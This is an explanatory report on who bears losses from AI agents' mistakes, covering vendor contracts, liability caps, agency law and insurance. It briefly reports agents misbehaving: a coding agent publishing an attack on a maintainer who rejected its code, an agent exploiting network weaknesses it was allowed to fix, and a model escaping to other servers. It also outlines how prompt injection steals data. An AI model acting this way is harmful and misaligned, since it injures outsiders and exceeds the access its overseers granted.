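When an AI agent deletes an accounting firm's records or pays the wrong supplier, the firm's best chance of recovering money from the vendor is usually a claim under its contract with the vendor. The economic loss rule leaves most purely financial losses to contract law, so the parties can decide who pays. Vendors generally limit what they owe to a small part of the likely loss.

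### What the vendor promised

Contracts classify failures by which promise the vendor broke. Vendors sell most agents as software subscriptions, which mainly promise access to a working platform. The law firm Mayer Brown's note *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) gives 99.99% availability as a common standard. If an agent deletes the wrong invoices while the platform is available, the vendor has still kept that promise.

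A vendor that sells a service promises to do the work competently. If it deletes the wrong invoices, it may have breached the contract, much as an accountant who did so would have made a professional service error. A contract can create this duty even though courts rarely treat software companies as professionals.

Vendors also promise to protect customers' data, and some accept more liability if they fail. Whether a deletion breaks that promise depends on the contract's definitions. Bridge, Costales and colleagues' *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* offers model wording in which a "Security Event" includes the unauthorised destruction of a customer's data. The accounting firm could argue that the deletion qualifies, and the vendor would reply that the firm had given the agent permission to delete things. The toolkit's separate definition of an "AI Security Incident" lists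 prompt injection, other attacks and some leaks, but not an agent's own mistakes.

### Goods, services and implied warranties

A warranty is a promise about quality. Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state except Louisiana has adopted, automatically adds some warranties, but only to contracts for the sale of goods. Under the implied warranty of merchantability, a merchant's goods must be fit for their ordinary purpose. If the seller knows that the buyer has a particular purpose and is relying on the seller's judgment, the goods must suit that purpose.

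These warranties are valuable because they let the buyer claim financial loss without proving carelessness. The company whose malpractice claim failed in *Chatlos* still won about $202,000 for breach of warranty, although its computer system had cost about $46,000. The court awarded the difference in value between the system the company received and one with the promised functions.

A seller of services usually owes only reasonable care and skill. If a contract combines goods and services, courts commonly ask which part predominates. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court treated software as goods, comparing it to music on a compact disc. A cloud-based agent is less like a compact disc because the customer never receives a copy, and many courts treat subscriptions to cloud software as services.

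The distinction matters mainly when a vendor left out the warranty disclaimer or buried it in small print, because a seller of goods can remove the implied warranties with a conspicuous phrase such as "as is". Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* use that phrase and also disclaim merchantability and fitness for a particular purpose. If the accounting firm's vendor has similar terms, the firm gains little by proving that it bought goods.

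### What each clause costs the vendor

Suppose the firm pays the vendor $2,000 a year to use the agent on one client's account. As before, there is a 2% chance each year of a $50,000 deletion, which the firm must repay to its client. The narrow approval step would halve that risk, saving an expected $500 a year. It costs the vendor $60 and the firm $200 in staff time, so it is worth building. But liability gives the vendor a reason to build it only if the vendor's expected liability is above $120 a year, because the step would halve that amount.

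The vendor expects to pay $1,000 a year if it warrants that the agent will ask before deleting anything permanently and nothing limits its liability. It expects to pay nothing if it sells the agent "as is". Some suppliers offer a warranty in between. OpenAI, for example, warranted in its business agreement of May 2025 that its services would match their documentation in all material respects. Such a warranty protects the customer less if the documentation warns that the agent makes mistakes.

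The next clause usually excludes "consequential" or "indirect" losses. Roughly, a direct loss is the natural result of the breach, such as the cost of replacing faulty software. A consequential loss, such as a missed sale, depends on the customer's circumstances. Lawyers often disagree about which losses are which, so many vendors list examples. Anthropic lists lost profits, revenue and data. If an arbitrator treated $10,000 of the firm's loss as direct and the rest as excluded, the vendor's expected cost would fall to $200. Courts often enforce these exclusions between businesses. In an earlier appeal in *Chatlos*, the court upheld one even though the seller had failed to make the repairs it had promised.

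A liability cap then limits the total damages owed. Anthropic's cap is the "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months". With a similar cap, the accounting firm's vendor would owe at most $2,000, and its expected cost would be $40. Anthropic's cap also covers negligence and strict product liability, so a customer cannot avoid the cap by calling the failure a product defect.

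Courts do not enforce every cap. California law governs Anthropic's contracts with American customers, and the California Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. English courts can also reject a cap in a business's standard terms if it is unreasonable. In *St Albans v. International Computers* (1996), faulty software led a council to overestimate its population and lose about £1.3 million. The court refused to enforce the supplier's £100,000 cap, partly because the supplier carried £50 million of insurance.

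Some contracts have a higher cap for data breaches, often called a super cap. If that cap were five times the annual fee, the vendor would owe up to $10,000 and expect to pay $200 a year, but only if the deletion counted as a data breach. The firm therefore has a strong reason to describe the deletion as a security failure, and the vendor to call it an ordinary error. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer could claim for indirect losses if OpenAI breached its security commitments, but could still recover no more than twelve months' fees.

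If the vendor agreed to indemnify the firm without a cap for clients' claims about the agent's mistakes, the vendor's expected cost would return to $1,000. Suppliers usually make this promise only for intellectual property claims. Anthropic, for example, will defend paying customers against claims that its services or their outputs infringe someone's rights, and the liability cap does not apply. Its contracts therefore give it a much stronger reason to avoid copyright claims than to prevent deletions.

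| Contract terms | Most the vendor owes for the deletion | Vendor's expected cost per year | What it saves by building the $60 approval step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty with no limits | $50,000 | $1,000 | $500 |
| "As is" | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Warranty, with most of the loss excluded | $10,000 | $200 | $100 |
| Warranty, with a cap of one year's fees | $2,000 | $40 | $20 |
| Security breach, with a cap of five years' fees | $10,000 | $200 | $100 |
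| Uncapped indemnity for the client's claim | $50,000 | $1,000 | $500 |

The vendor's cap also protects the developer. A vendor that has paid the firm $2,000 can claim little more than that from the developer whose model caused the deletion, even if the developer's terms allow a claim. A developer's contract can also shift losses to the vendor. OpenAI's 2025 agreement required business customers to indemnify it, without a cap, for other people's claims related to the applications they built. A vendor that built an agent on OpenAI's model could therefore have to pay OpenAI's costs if an outsider sued OpenAI over that agent.

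### How AI contracts compare with other software contracts

Suppliers have begun to write terms specifically for agents. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users of its agentic features "responsible for actions they take", including purchases. Users must also set appropriate limits and review what the agent does. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates these responsibilities to 30 September. Holding users responsible makes sense when they give careless instructions, but the wording also covers the model's own mistakes.

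The most cited comparison of AI contracts with other software contracts appears in Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, published through Stanford's CodeX centre in March 2025. The comparison uses data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts.

| Term | AI contracts | Software subscriptions generally |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
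| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits the vendor to follow all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Lets the vendor use customer data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

Caps are almost as common in ordinary software contracts, so AI vendors differ from other software vendors mainly in promising less. Without a warranty, a customer may have no breach to claim for, whatever the cap. But Mack does not say how many AI contracts TermScout compared or how it chose them, so the percentages are only a rough guide. They also don't describe every large supplier. Anthropic's terms, for example, forbid it to train models on business customers' content. TermScout also notes that negotiation often adds warranties missing from vendors' templates.

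### From subscriptions to outsourcing

Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), another law firm's note, argues that standard technology contracts exclude the losses that agents are most likely to cause. An agent might reduce a business's profits by mispricing a product, destroy its data by deleting a code repository, cause regulatory fines or drive customers away. Many contracts exclude all of these losses, and the customer may have to bear them even if it configured the agent correctly. The argument matches Anthropic's list of exclusions, though it applies less clearly to an agent that pays $50,000 to the wrong supplier. The customer could call that a direct loss, but the cap would still limit how much it could recover.

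In the same month, Mayer Brown argued that contracts for agents are moving from software subscriptions toward the terms companies use when they outsource work to people. Under these terms, the vendor promises to complete defined tasks and to keep the agent within an agreed "delegation of authority". It warrants that the agent will work as competently as a person, keeps logs that the customer can inspect, and may indemnify the customer if the agent exceeds its authority. Mayer Brown recommends this approach for ready-made agents that the customer can barely adjust. A customer that builds its own agent with general tools has more control, so a subscription contract fits better.

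This division would often place the loss on the party best able to prevent it, but some contract terms could let the vendor avoid that loss. Mayer Brown suggests accuracy targets, such as processing 99% of invoices correctly. An agent that makes 5,000 changes a year, one of them a disastrous deletion, is 99.98% accurate, so the vendor would meet such a target and owe nothing under it. Mayer Brown also suggests that the indemnity might not cover actions that the customer's staff approved. In the accounting example, hurried staff approve half of the bad deletions. With that exception, the approval step would cut the vendor's expected cost from $1,000 to zero but would cut the total expected loss only to $500.

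There is little evidence that signed contracts have moved this way. Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (March 2026) found that vendors were still selling most agents on standard subscription terms with little or no modification. The best figures come from Common Paper, which provides free standard contracts. Its *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) draws on 16,140 signed agreements, including non-disclosure agreements, from 2,223 companies. In the year to June 2026, 96% of its software contracts capped general liability at one times the fees.

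About 20% of those contracts contained a negotiated edit about AI, up from under 4% in 2024. Many of the new clauses favour vendors, for example by stating that the customer controls how the AI behaves and is therefore responsible for its outputs. Customers won some concessions. The share of contracts with unlimited liability for certain claims rose from 1.1% to 10.2% in a year, but those claims tend to involve extreme conduct such as fraud or gross negligence. Super caps also became more common, but more of them were now set at twice the fees than at five times. In the accounting example, the $60 approval step would save the vendor only $40 under a cap of twice the fees.

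Signed contracts have changed, but mostly not in the way Mayer Brown describes. The share that included a service level agreement fell from 29% in 2024 to 26%. But Common Paper's data may miss large outsourcing deals, where Clifford Chance expects customers to have more bargaining power.

### When an agent's agreement binds its user

An agent can also cause a loss by agreeing to something its user did not want. Two American statutes partly settle whether the user is bound. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, but it applies only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", which other law determines.

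Whether a human representative's deal binds the person represented, called the principal, depends on authority. Actual authority comes from what the principal told the representative to do. Apparent authority exists when something the principal did leads another party to reasonably believe that the representative can make the deal. For example, a company that appoints a purchasing manager is usually bound by the manager's routine orders, even if they exceed a spending limit the company set privately. Without either kind of authority, the principal is not bound unless it later accepts the deal.

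These rules do not apply directly to AI agents, because the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats a computer program as its user's tool, not a representative. Courts have taken a similar view. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), an insurer's computer had reinstated a lapsed policy to cover the date of an accident. A federal appeals court treated the computer's error as the company's own and held the company to the policy. Under this approach, a user is bound by whatever a reasonable person would think the user had agreed to. A court may still release the user from a mistake that the other side knew about or should have noticed.

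Sebastian Heyneman's case shows how difficult this can be. Yao recounts that Heyneman's agent, while seeking a speaking slot at Davos, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and accepted a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. When Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

Yao mentions no court ruling on the sponsorship and thinks ordinary language about authorisation could support either side. If American law applied, the businessman could argue that Heyneman had let the agent negotiate in his name, and that sponsors often get speaking slots. Heyneman could reply that he had done nothing to suggest the agent could spend about $31,000. Heyneman's case would be stronger if the businessman knew he was dealing with an AI agent, because he could have checked with Heyneman in one email.

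If users are always bound by their agents' deals, they have good reason to set spending limits, but the people their agents deal with have little reason to check. If users are never bound, nobody can safely accept an agent's offer. A rule based on what the other side could reasonably believe gives both sides some reason to be careful. It does not give the vendor a reason to build in a spending limit for all its customers. Terms like OpenAI's, which make users responsible for transactions, give the vendor no contractual reason to do so either.

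Customers can negotiate for such limits. *Agentic AI*, a set of sample clauses from the law firm Vorys, includes one that bars an agent from accepting online terms on the customer's behalf. In another, the vendor promises that the agent "cannot knowingly exceed" its authorisation or spending limit. The word "knowingly" weakens that promise, because the vendor could argue that an agent that misread its instructions did not know it was exceeding its limits. A limit that the vendor and customer agree on privately may not bind someone who reasonably relied on the agent's apparent authority.

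### Whether informed businesses will solve the problem

One defence of these contracts is that businesses can protect their own interests. The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that parties who can bargain at little cost will reach the efficient outcome whichever of them the law initially holds liable. In the accounting example, the approval step saves the firm $500 in expected losses and costs it $200 in staff time, so the firm should be willing to pay up to $300 for the feature. Providing it costs the vendor $60. At a price of $150 both would gain, even if the vendor sold the agent "as is". A low liability cap can also make sense for a customer that would rather pay less for the agent and keep its own backups.

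The firm will buy the approval step only if it knows how risky the agent is. If it believes the chance of a deletion is 0.2% instead of 2%, the step appears to save only $50, which is less than the $200 it takes in staff time. The firm would then refuse the step even if the vendor offered it for free. Large companies face the same difficulty. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) warns that "Neither party can model the risk well", because the technology is new and its behaviour varies.

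Bargaining also has to be worth its cost, and the approval step's total gain of $240 a year would not pay for many hours of a lawyer's time. Clifford Chance notes that customers may be unable to negotiate the terms of off-the-shelf tools. Customers do sometimes change terms they understand. Common Paper found that the share of contracts prohibiting the vendor from training AI on customer data rose from under 1% in 2024 to 14% in 2026. Asking for that prohibition is much easier than estimating the right cap for an agent's mistakes.

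The more parties a project involves, the harder it is to divide the risk. Mayer Brown considers projects in which a specialist, called an integrator, connects AI agents to a company's systems. It recommends that whoever controls a decision bear more of the risk, but accepts that this is often hard to apply, because a failure may result from a combination of a change to the model, the integrator's choice of tools and errors in the company's data. The integrator will resist guaranteeing a model it does not control, while the model's developer offers only narrow indemnities. The company bears any loss that the contracts do not assign to the integrator or the developer.

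Even perfect bargaining between the vendor and the deployer would not protect outsiders, because neither business has a reason to pay for a precaution that benefits only people who cannot make either of them pay compensation. Yao describes a software maintainer who reported in February 2026 that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly not reviewed the post. A contract between the operator and a vendor could decide which of them would pay if the maintainer won a lawsuit, but the maintainer had no chance to negotiate for a review before publication.

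## Which insurance policy pays, and what the insurer demands in return

A business that owes others money, or loses its own, because of an AI agent's mistake may be able to claim on its insurance. Most businesses buy several policies, each for a different kind of loss. Every policy has a trigger, the event that must happen before the insurer owes anything, and a list of exclusions. A loss caused by an agent can trigger two policies, one or none.

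### What each policy covers

| Policy | What triggers it | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | A claim for accidental injury or property damage, or for certain other wrongs such as libel | Electronic data, purely financial loss and, in many policies, professional services |
| Errors-and-omissions | A client's claim that the insured's professional or technology service caused a loss | The insured's own losses and, in most technology policies, bodily injury |
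| Cyber | A security failure or a breach of personal data; in some policies, an accidental system outage | Mistakes that involve none of these |
| Crime | Theft or fraud | Honest mistakes |

Insurers wrote many of these exclusions so that two policies would not cover the same loss. For example, the standard general liability form excludes electronic data from its definition of tangible property, which leaves lost data to cyber insurance. A federal appeals court reached a similar result under older wording in *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003). Customers had complained that AOL's software damaged data and programs on their computers, and the court held that AOL's insurer did not have to defend the company.

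The exclusions can leave some harms that neither policy covers. Suppose a vendor's agent sends the wrong setting to a warehouse robot, which injures a worker. The vendor's general liability insurer may argue that choosing the setting was a professional service, which its policy excludes, while the errors-and-omissions insurer points out that its policy excludes bodily injury. If both are right, the vendor has to pay for the injury with its own money.

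Insurance also affects how claimants describe a loss. In most states, a general liability insurer must pay for the insured's defence if the complaint alleges something the policy might cover, even if the claim later fails. Liability policies generally exclude deliberate harm. A claimant who hopes to collect from an insurer therefore has a reason to allege carelessness instead of intent, and to choose the legal category that fits the defendant's largest policy.

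### How an authorised mistake can fall between policies

Suppose the accounting firm's agent pays $50,000 of the firm's own money to the wrong supplier, which spends it and goes bankrupt. The general liability policy does not apply because nobody suffered an injury or property damage. The errors-and-omissions policy does not apply because no client is making a claim. The cyber policy does not apply because nobody broke into the firm's systems, and the crime policy probably does not either, because nobody stole the money. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, a large insurer's guide for its customers, lists an almost identical event and warns that many crime policies "do not cover pure error".

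If the agent had paid out a client's money instead, the client could claim against the firm, and the errors-and-omissions policy would probably pay. The mistake is the same in both cases, but the firm's insurance covers it only when the money belonged to someone else.

An insurance claim often fails because the agent had permission to act. In *Universal American v. National Union* (2015), a health insurer lost more than $18 million to fraudulent claims that healthcare providers entered into its computer system. Its policy covered the fraudulent entry of data, but New York's highest court held that this meant entry by hackers, not false information from authorised users. An agent working with valid credentials resembles an authorised user, much as it does under computer-access law, and it usually has no fraudulent purpose either.

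Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters story from August, reports that MSIG, QBE, Beazley and other insurers are reviewing the wording of their cyber policies. In its example, a company lets an agent into its network to fix security weaknesses, and the agent exploits one of them, moves through the network and exposes sensitive data. Nobody attacked the company, and the agent had permission to be there. Most of the insurers are clarifying how their existing wording applies instead of adding exclusions. QBE, for instance, says its policies still cover an AI-related event that leads to a conventional cyber incident. But if an agent works as designed and makes a costly decision, some insurers may classify that as a non-cyber event.

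Kenneally (2025), in *Artificial Insurance*, compared seven types of policy with 15 kinds of AI risk and judged autonomous actions to be one of the largest gaps in coverage. Kenneally writes that insurers rarely cover such actions unless someone can link the loss to a security failure. The comparison rests on expert judgment, not on claims that insurers have paid or refused.

Errors-and-omissions insurance best fits mistakes that harm a client. When AI is part of a technology service sold for a fee and causes a client financial loss, says Jeff Kulikowski of the insurer Westfield Specialty, "we see it as a service error, not a product failure" (*AI Risk Is Here — and Insurers Are Learning to Write the Rules*, Risk & Insurance, 2026). A vendor can therefore insure its AI agent's mistakes as service errors, even though courts rarely hold software companies to a professional standard.

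This cover helps the vendor's customers less than it might seem. A liability insurer pays only what the vendor legally owes, so if the contract caps the vendor's liability at $2,000, the customer gets at most $2,000 from the insurer. Many errors-and-omissions policies also exclude guarantees and other promises that go beyond what the law would require without them. A vendor that accepts an uncapped indemnity or guarantees its agent's accuracy may therefore have to cover that promise itself. This gives vendors another reason to refuse the outsourcing-style terms that Mayer Brown recommends.

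### Silent AI

Until recently, most policies did not mention AI. The term "silent AI" refers to losses that a policy may cover because its wording neither includes nor excludes them. If a policy covers accidental injuries and does not mention AI, an injury that an AI agent causes still counts as accidental. American courts also tend to interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it.

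Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. In 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread worldwide and disabled tens of thousands of computers at the drug company Merck. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that did not clearly exclude cyberattacks. Its insurers argued that Russia was behind the program, so an exclusion for acts of war applied. A New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that the exclusion did not apply, and the remaining insurers settled the following year. By then, the insurance market Lloyd's of London had told its insurers to state clearly whether their policies covered cyber losses. Other insurers added exclusions, and businesses bought separate cyber policies. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, sees the same pattern developing faster with AI.

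A policy's silence on AI can help a business after a loss, but it weakens the business's incentive to prevent one. An insurer that hasn't considered AI doesn't ask whether the accounting firm's agent can delete records without approval, so restricting the agent doesn't lower the firm's premium.

### The Verisk and Berkley exclusions

In January 2026 the data company Verisk, whose ISO unit drafts the standard forms that many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of them:

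- **CG 40 47** removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.
- **CG 40 48** removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury, such as libel.
- **CG 35 08** removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy section on products and completed work.

Lyons explains that the first form defines generative AI as a machine-learning system or model that can create content or responses, including code. An agent built on a language model easily fits that definition. But the forms can only remove cover that a general liability policy would otherwise provide, so they matter to a vendor whose agent misdirects a warehouse robot but make little difference to an accounting firm whose agent deletes records or misdirects a payment, because the firm's general liability policy already didn't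 cover those losses.

The words "arising out of" could make the exclusions very broad. Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, notes that courts often require only some causal connection. Suppose a shop uses a chatbot to write its cleaning rota, the rota schedules mopping for a busy hour, and a customer slips on the wet floor. An insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, though the shop would attribute it to the wet floor. Lawyers who represent policyholders argue on their blog, Policyholder Pulse, that even broad exclusions may not apply to the facts of a particular claim. Courts usually interpret exclusions narrowly and make the insurer prove that they apply.

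W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has filed a broader exclusion (PC 51380) for directors' and officers', errors-and-omissions and fiduciary policies. According to Ropes & Gray, wording in filings by Berkley and other insurers bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, or any product or service that incorporates it. An exclusion like this could remove coverage under the one policy that would probably have paid when the accounting firm's agent harmed a client.

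Errors-and-omissions policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the mistake happened. If an agent makes a tax error in 2026 and the client discovers it in 2027, an exclusion added at renewal could leave the firm without cover for a mistake it thought was insured.

AI exclusions also change how the firm wants to describe its failure. It would prefer to tell its insurer that an accountant forgot to check the ledger, so that it can collect, but to defend itself against the client by saying that its accountants were careful and the software failed unpredictably. It cannot easily argue both, and an insurer with a broad enough exclusion could refuse to pay either way.

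Nobody has published a reliable count of the policies that contain these exclusions. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July, of which 2,369 were in force. These figures come from Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance, and they count filings with state regulators, not policies. One insurer can file the same form in dozens of states and then attach it to every policy or to none. *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed to adopt AI exclusions, but not all of them have put the exclusions into effect. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the standard forms, told Jergler in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

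No court appears to have interpreted any of these exclusions by early December 2026. Until one does, neither the shop with the wet floor nor its insurer can be confident of winning.

### What insurers publicly claim to cover

The most detailed map of the market is Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They listed 55 AI threats, such as prompt injection and invented facts, and 26 insurance products, existing types of policy and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations from public material, and they settled disagreements by discussion. In 969 combinations, the product had nothing to do with the threat or public evidence was lacking. The other 461 divided as follows:

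| Position | Combinations | Share of the 461 |
|---|---|---|
| The seller claims to cover the threat | 243 | 52.7% |
| The wording is silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| The product excludes the threat | 91 | 19.7% |

Leung and colleagues count a threat as covered if a product page names it, whatever the policy itself says. They did not examine signed policies or paid claims, and they call the share of claimed cover an upper bound. Their figures therefore do not mean that insurers would pay for half of AI losses.

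The result also depends heavily on which products are in the list. Fourteen of the 26 are AI-specific products or additions to other policies, and four of these account for 137 of the 243 claims of cover. The entire market for standard cyber insurance is a single entry, so it counts only as much as a new product with a handful of customers. The Verisk forms count as excluding only three threats because the coding was deliberately narrow, but a court could read the forms much more broadly.

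Sellers also do not necessarily cover the most common problems. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Sellers said seven products covered model drift, in which a system becomes less accurate as the world changes, but the study found no incidents of it. They said only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

### When one model fails for many clients

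Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 accounting clients, each with a 2% chance a year of a deletion that costs $50,000. It expects 20 deletions a year, costing $1 million in total. If the deletions are independent, there will almost never be more than 35 in a year, so the insurer can safely promise to pay every claim while holding only a modest reserve.

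Now suppose the clients' agents all run on the same model, and the only danger is a faulty update that would make every agent delete records. If the chance of such an update is 2% a year, the average loss is still $1 million a year. But the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $50 million in the year of the update, so it must keep that much available at all times. If investors demand an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, each client has to pay about $4,000 on top of its $1,000 expected loss, and most would rather go uninsured.

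Real losses would lie between these extremes, but a few developers supply the models behind a very large number of agents. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, whom Leung and colleagues cite, argues that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but cannot readily price a mistake by one AI provider that affects many companies. Hurricanes also cause many losses at once, but an insurer can limit how many houses it covers in Florida and balance them with houses elsewhere. Spreading customers across countries and industries does not help if they all use the same model.

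Software caused a loss of this kind in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated that the crash cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10% to 20%. Insurers coped, partly because so much of the loss was uninsured.

Claims Journal reports that some insurers are discussing exclusions for failures of a single AI model or platform. Such an exclusion would leave deployers with losses they can do little to prevent. They can keep backups or arrange to switch to a second model, but only the developer can test an update before releasing it. Because the deployers' insurers have no contract with the developer, they can influence it only indirectly, for example by charging more to cover agents that run on a model with a poor record.

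### Whether insurance makes businesses more careful

Insurance can make a business less careful because the insurer bears the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. In the simplest version of the accounting example, an uninsured firm buys the $600 backup because it prevents a 2% chance of a $50,000 loss, or $1,000 on average. If an insurer covers the entire loss for a fixed premium, the firm saves nothing by buying the backup.

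An insurer can restore the incentive by making the firm pay part of each loss (a deductible) and by charging careful firms less. With a $10,000 deductible, the backup saves the firm an expected $200. The insurer expects to save the other $800 and could offer all of it as a discount. The backup is then worth $1,000 to the firm again, but only if the insurer can verify the backup for free. If an audit costs $500 per client, the insurer can afford a discount of only $300. The backup then saves the firm $500 in total, so the firm will not spend $600 on it. In this example, insurance encourages the backup only if checking it costs less than $400.

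Questionnaires are cheaper than audits, but customers may answer them wrongly. An insurer can discourage this by cancelling the policy of a customer that gave false answers. In 2022 Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and the company agreed to give up its policy. But if an insurer cancels a policy after an agent has harmed a client, the client may be left with a claim against a firm that cannot pay.

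Insurers are starting to ask similar questions about AI. Ropes & Gray note that some require customers to disclose how they use and govern it as a condition of cover. According to Risk & Insurance, underwriters, who decide which risks to accept and at what price, look for good audit trails and a person who can override the system. Zhu (2026) argues in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that underwriters should focus on what the agent has authority to do, which systems it can change, and which actions need approval. The same model creates little risk when it drafts letters under supervision and much more when it can send payments. An insurer that charged more for the riskier use would give the accounting firm a reason to limit its agent's permissions.

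If an agent can see private data, read untrusted material such as incoming email, and send information out, an attacker can use prompt injection to steal the data. Removing any one of the three abilities blocks this route, but Leung and colleagues found no public insurance product that appeared to price the combination directly.

### When regulation by insurance works

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out the conditions under which insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

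The first question is whether businesses take too little care without insurance. They may lack the assets to pay for the harm they cause, underestimate rare disasters, or leave safety research to competitors. If liability and the market already produce the right amount of care, insurers cannot improve on it. The second question is whether insurers will do enough to offset the moral hazard they create. Trout's answer depends on the type of customer, risk and insurer, and on the structure of the insurance market.

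Trout expects insurers to have less influence over harm to a seller's own customers, because customers can also punish an unsafe seller by leaving. The accounting firm whose records the vendor's agent deletes is such a customer. But insurers can still help when customers cannot tell safe products from unsafe ones. Car insurers, for example, jointly fund a research institute that publishes crash-safety ratings. An insurer with claims from thousands of accounting firms could learn which agents lose the most records and charge firms more for coverage if they use those agents. A vendor with a safer agent could then attract customers through lower premiums. Insurers would have to record which agent and version caused each loss, and the figures could be out of date as soon as the vendor changed the model.

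Trout sees more potential in rare disasters that harm outsiders. One example is a model that escapes to other servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes. OpenAI's agents did something similar to Hugging Face the following year, on a smaller scale. An insurer with a lot of money at stake cannot wait for claims data, so it has to investigate beforehand. Trout favours a specialised insurer owned jointly by the developers, but doubts that they would create one unless the law required it.

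The model for this is the American nuclear industry. Its jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires every plant operator it covers to belong to an industry body that inspects plants, and it uses the inspections to set premiums. Trout acknowledges that the industry created this arrangement only after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which happened even though operators already had liability insurance from a conventional insurer. The industry also had a government regulator that could close a plant, so its safety record cannot show how much insurance would achieve by itself.

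Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, and its record is mixed. Kenneally says that businesses adopted multi-factor authentication much faster after insurers began to require it, but gives no figures. The wave of ransomware attacks that led insurers to require it also gave businesses their own reason to adopt it, so the two effects are hard to separate. Kenneally says that after at least ten years, insurers and security specialists still do not agree on which precautions work best. Insurers underpriced ransomware until about 2021, and Kenneally expects that they are underpricing AI risks now.

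Cyber insurance may even have made it harder to learn from failures. After a breach, insurers often send customers to a lawyer, who hires the technical investigators. In research that Trout cites, Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found that these lawyers often discourage written reports because an opponent might obtain them in a lawsuit. If insurers handle agent failures the same way, they could lose the evidence they need to set premiums and demand better safeguards.

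### Policies written for AI

Some insurers now sell policies that name AI losses, which reduces arguments about which category a loss falls into. Leung and colleagues describe two such policies meant to connect cover to the quality of the AI system. Their evidence for both comes from the sellers' public material.

AIUC offers up to $50 million of liability cover, linked to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. The company says the policy covers AI agents that invent facts, infringe intellectual property or leak data. If a failed audit means no cover, a vendor has a reason to fix its agent. A passed audit also gives customers some evidence that the agent is safe. An auditor that will also pay for failures has more reason to be strict than one that only collects a fee. But AIUC is a managing general agent, which means it designs and sells policies while other insurers fund the claims,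 so how much it loses when an audited AI agent fails depends on its arrangements with those insurers.

The reinsurer Munich Re has sold a different product, aiSure, since 2018. The vendor guarantees its customers that its system will perform to an agreed level, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. A customer would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, only that the system fell short of that level. Munich Re can limit its exposure by capping each guarantee and requiring regular reports. But an agent could meet the agreed level and still delete a client's records, as it could with an accuracy target in a contract.

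Neither seller has published how often it pays claims or any figures showing that its customers have fewer failures. Most of the other AI products have existed for less than two years, which is too short for rare losses to appear. A good audit could prevent harm, but insurers cannot yet show which audit requirements are worth their cost.

### How an exclusion affects the deployer

An AI exclusion can make a business more careful, because the insurer will not pay for the harm. The effect depends on how much the business can afford to lose. The table compares two accounting firms, one with $500,000 in assets and one with $20,000, that would each owe a client $50,000 for a deletion. In the second row, the insurer spends $100 per client on checking backups and passes on the rest of its saving.

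| Firm's insurance | What a $600 backup saves the richer firm | What it saves the poorer firm | What the client recovers after a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover at a fixed premium | $0 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Full cover with a discount for backups | $900 | $900 | $50,000 |
| Policy excludes AI losses | $1,000 | $400 | $50,000 from the richer firm, at most $20,000 from the poorer one |

The exclusion leads the richer firm to buy the backup. The poorer firm does not, because it can lose no more than $20,000. Its client is left without $30,000 of compensation. The discounted policy would work for both firms, but Shavell's analysis suggests that the poorer firm has little reason to buy it.

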